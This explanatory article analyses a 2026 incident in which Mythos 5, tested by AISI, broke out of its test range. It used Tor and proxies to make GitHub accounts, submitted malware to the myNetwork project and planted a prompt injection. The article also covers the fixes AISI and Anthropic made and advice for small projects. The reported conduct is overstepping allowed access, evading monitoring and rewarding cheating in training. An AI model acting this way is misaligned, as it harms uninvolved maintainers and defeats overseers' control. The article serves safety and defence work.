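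AISI's monitoring flagged the Tor traffic but had no way to stop the pull request. An ordinary connection to GitHub might not have stood out. AISI wrote that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. That depends on what the monitor checks. One that reads a model's reasoning for bad intentions may let the behaviour pass because the model reasons that everything is simulated, as Anthropic found with its own monitor. A rule against registering accounts outside the range would be more reliable, because it applies whatever the agent believes.

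GitHub's sign-up check stopped the agent when it used Tor but not when it used a proxy. Even a perfect bot check would be a weak defence against malware, because a human attacker can solve a CAPTCHA and submit the same code. GitHub suspended the accounts only afterwards.

Demir's review worked, though nobody had arranged it, and so did the container in which he tested the code.

The maintainer's refusal was the only one of these barriers that could keep the code out of the project by itself.

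### Was the margin narrow?

AISI judged that the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. That is right for myNetwork if success means getting malware into the project, but it fits some of the other cases less well. In another run, an agent got its code to execute inside GitHub's containers, a technical barrier that limited what the code could do.

The evidence doesn't support even a rough estimate of how likely the maintainer was to merge the code without Demir's warning. The bug fix worked, and nothing published shows that the maintainer was suspicious before Demir spoke up. But the maintainer had not merged the pull request when Demir found it, and might have read a stranger's contribution to such a quiet project carefully anyway.

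Without Demir, the malware would probably have reached the maintainer's computer and a handful of others at most, because each release got only two or three downloads. AISI would probably still have found the pull request on 28 July, because the agent seems to have started using Tor before it opened the request. AISI and GitHub could then have warned the maintainer within days. This estimate assumes that the agent would not have stolen credentials from one of those computers and used them to attack a larger project.

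Demir also found the prompt injection on myPhotos, so without him that trap might have stayed in place until AISI discovered it.

In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Mythos 5 published its package without human review, and Gooding pointed out that automated scanners installed it before anyone stepped in. The comparison with myNetwork is imperfect because security companies routinely scan new PyPI packages, while probably very few machines would have picked up a new myNetwork release automatically. Still, the incident shows that a human decision before publication can matter a great deal.

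### What AISI has changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, in a post titled *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work. AISI also reported that it had made the three changes it promised in August:

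- **Internet access:** Staff have to justify giving agents access, which used to be the default in cyber tests, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring:** AISI watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside their scope.
- **Test design:** Staff assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and they check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

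Anthropic confirmed on 23 October that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

The limits on internet access are the most important of these changes. Checking that a task is solvable would have caught the faulty instructions, but agents in other runs broke the rules even when their instructions were correct. Monitoring can miss things, but an agent with no route to GitHub can't open a pull request there. AISI seems to agree, since it wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

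There will still be exceptions, because some tests need the internet to be realistic. For those, AISI will depend on its monitoring again.

AISI has also been searching its old tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. iTnews reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages. That is about 100 messages per transcript, compared with about 1,700 per run in the July test, so most of the older runs were probably much shorter and gave an agent less time to stray from its task. AISI's August post mentioned this audit but gave no findings.

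Even a search that found no incidents could have missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

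### What Anthropic has changed

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It had resumed both by 31 August.

Outside testers now have to agree to a set of rules if they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Many of the rules address something that went wrong at AISI:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers verify this before each one.
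- Testers confirm that the challenge can be solved.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and the test ends if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description can turn out to be false, and the model may then conclude that the limit no longer applies or that what it sees isn't real. An order still applies after a configuration error. AISI's replays give some support for this, since an explicit order stopped most of the attacks and facts alone did not.

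In August, Anthropic wrote that it was still developing similar rules for the partners who use Mythos 5 for defensive work.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also changed its training. Models like Mythos 5 learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards for good results. If a task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and added a version of the classifier to them, adapted so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk tasks were still on hold.

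An experiment gives some reason to think that better training tasks would help. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the AISI incident, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce this behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Mythos 5, and Anthropic's later investigation found no single cause.

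Anthropic did some of its work on this problem before the attack on myNetwork. In April, three months earlier, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty. Mythos 5 launched in June, so at least part of its training probably took place before the repairs. Anthropic also admitted that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks.

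### Has METR reviewed the incident?

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a review of the July incident. AISI announced on 4 August that it planned to work with METR on one, and Anthropic announced similar plans on 31 August. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was giving METR the transcripts and the access it needed.

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic that is separate from the planned one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though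 it removed nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

An independent review would be valuable because AISI and Anthropic have each investigated an incident they helped cause. METR could check, for example, whether the agent in July ever treated Demir as a real person, which is unclear from the published replays.

### Has GitHub changed anything?

GitHub suspended the fake accounts under its existing rules. Neither Reuters nor AISI mentioned a new rule or a stricter sign-up check.

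GitHub could check new users more strictly by asking for identity documents, but this would put off many honest contributors, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. It would also do little to stop someone with a stolen identity.

### What can a small project do?

The most useful habit is to judge the code and ignore how many people vouch for it. A warning like Demir's deserves more attention than an endorsement because the maintainer can check it against the code.

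Reviewing code takes time and skill, and volunteers may have little of either. They can save some effort by refusing any change that downloads and runs another program unless the contributor can explain why it must. For a small bug, maintainers can also treat the pull request as a bug report and write the fix themselves. This takes longer than merging the change and may disappoint an honest contributor who wanted credit.

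Maintainers should run unknown code only in a well-isolated container or virtual machine. Setting one up might take an afternoon, and using it makes every review slower. Testing a network scanner is harder because it has to be connected to a network. An isolated test network solves this but takes more effort to build.

Checking that the program installs and runs properly is also not enough. According to Gooding, one of the agent's three versions downloaded another script while making the installation look successful. A tester would have had to watch which servers the program contacted.

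The same caution applies to AI coding assistants. An assistant that reads strangers' bug reports should need permission before it runs a command, and it should have no access to the credentials used to publish releases. These limits make the tools less convenient, and people who approve dozens of harmless commands a day may start approving them without reading them.

A project can also use a GitHub setting that blocks a merge until someone with permission to change the code approves it, so a stranger's approval does not count. Requiring approval from a second trusted person also gives some protection if an attacker steals one maintainer's login. But many small projects have only one maintainer, and recruiting another has its own risks, as the XZ Utils case showed.

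A maintainer under pressure can go further and temporarily restrict comments to previous contributors. On myNetwork this would have kept out miraholt31 and Lena Brandt, but it would probably have kept out Demir too. I would not recommend it as a permanent setting for a project that depends on outsiders to notice what its owner misses.

All of this becomes harder if attacks become common, and Piergiorgio Ladisa worried that autonomous agents could greatly increase their number. If an attacker sends agents to 100 projects and 95 refuse the malware, the attacker still gets into five, and all 100 maintainers lose time. Gooding made a similar point about projects that are already short of people.

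AISI advised organisations to get the security basics right, check outside code carefully and require their suppliers to meet Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed security standard. This advice suits companies better than a student or hobbyist with one repository. Companies that use open-source software could help more by paying for some of the code review, since they benefit from it and volunteers do much of it for free.

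### Should developers slow down?

Demir told Reuters that the experience had made him more sympathetic to calls for caution at the leading AI companies. "They need to understand it better, rather than improving it further," he said.

AISI defends its testing as a way to find this kind of behaviour before more capable models come into wide use. That is compatible with what Demir wants, because developers can't understand a model's failures without looking for them. The test revealed a serious fault in Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI both learned from it.

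But Mythos 5 had launched in June, so some of Anthropic's partners already had the model when the July test found the fault. The test also exposed Demir and the maintainer to an attack they had not agreed to. The need for testing justifies running a dangerous model in a closed range, but not giving it a way to reach strangers when the testers could have prevented that.

Testing before release also depends on developers handing over their models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The US government had asked developers not to share them before release but later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report covered in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026). American companies may therefore give AISI early access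 again, though the change does not oblige them to.

Anthropic agrees with part of Demir's argument. In August it wrote that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible". Newer models can be safer, since Anthropic's did better than Mythos 5 in at least some tests, but a company that keeps releasing models has less time to understand each one.
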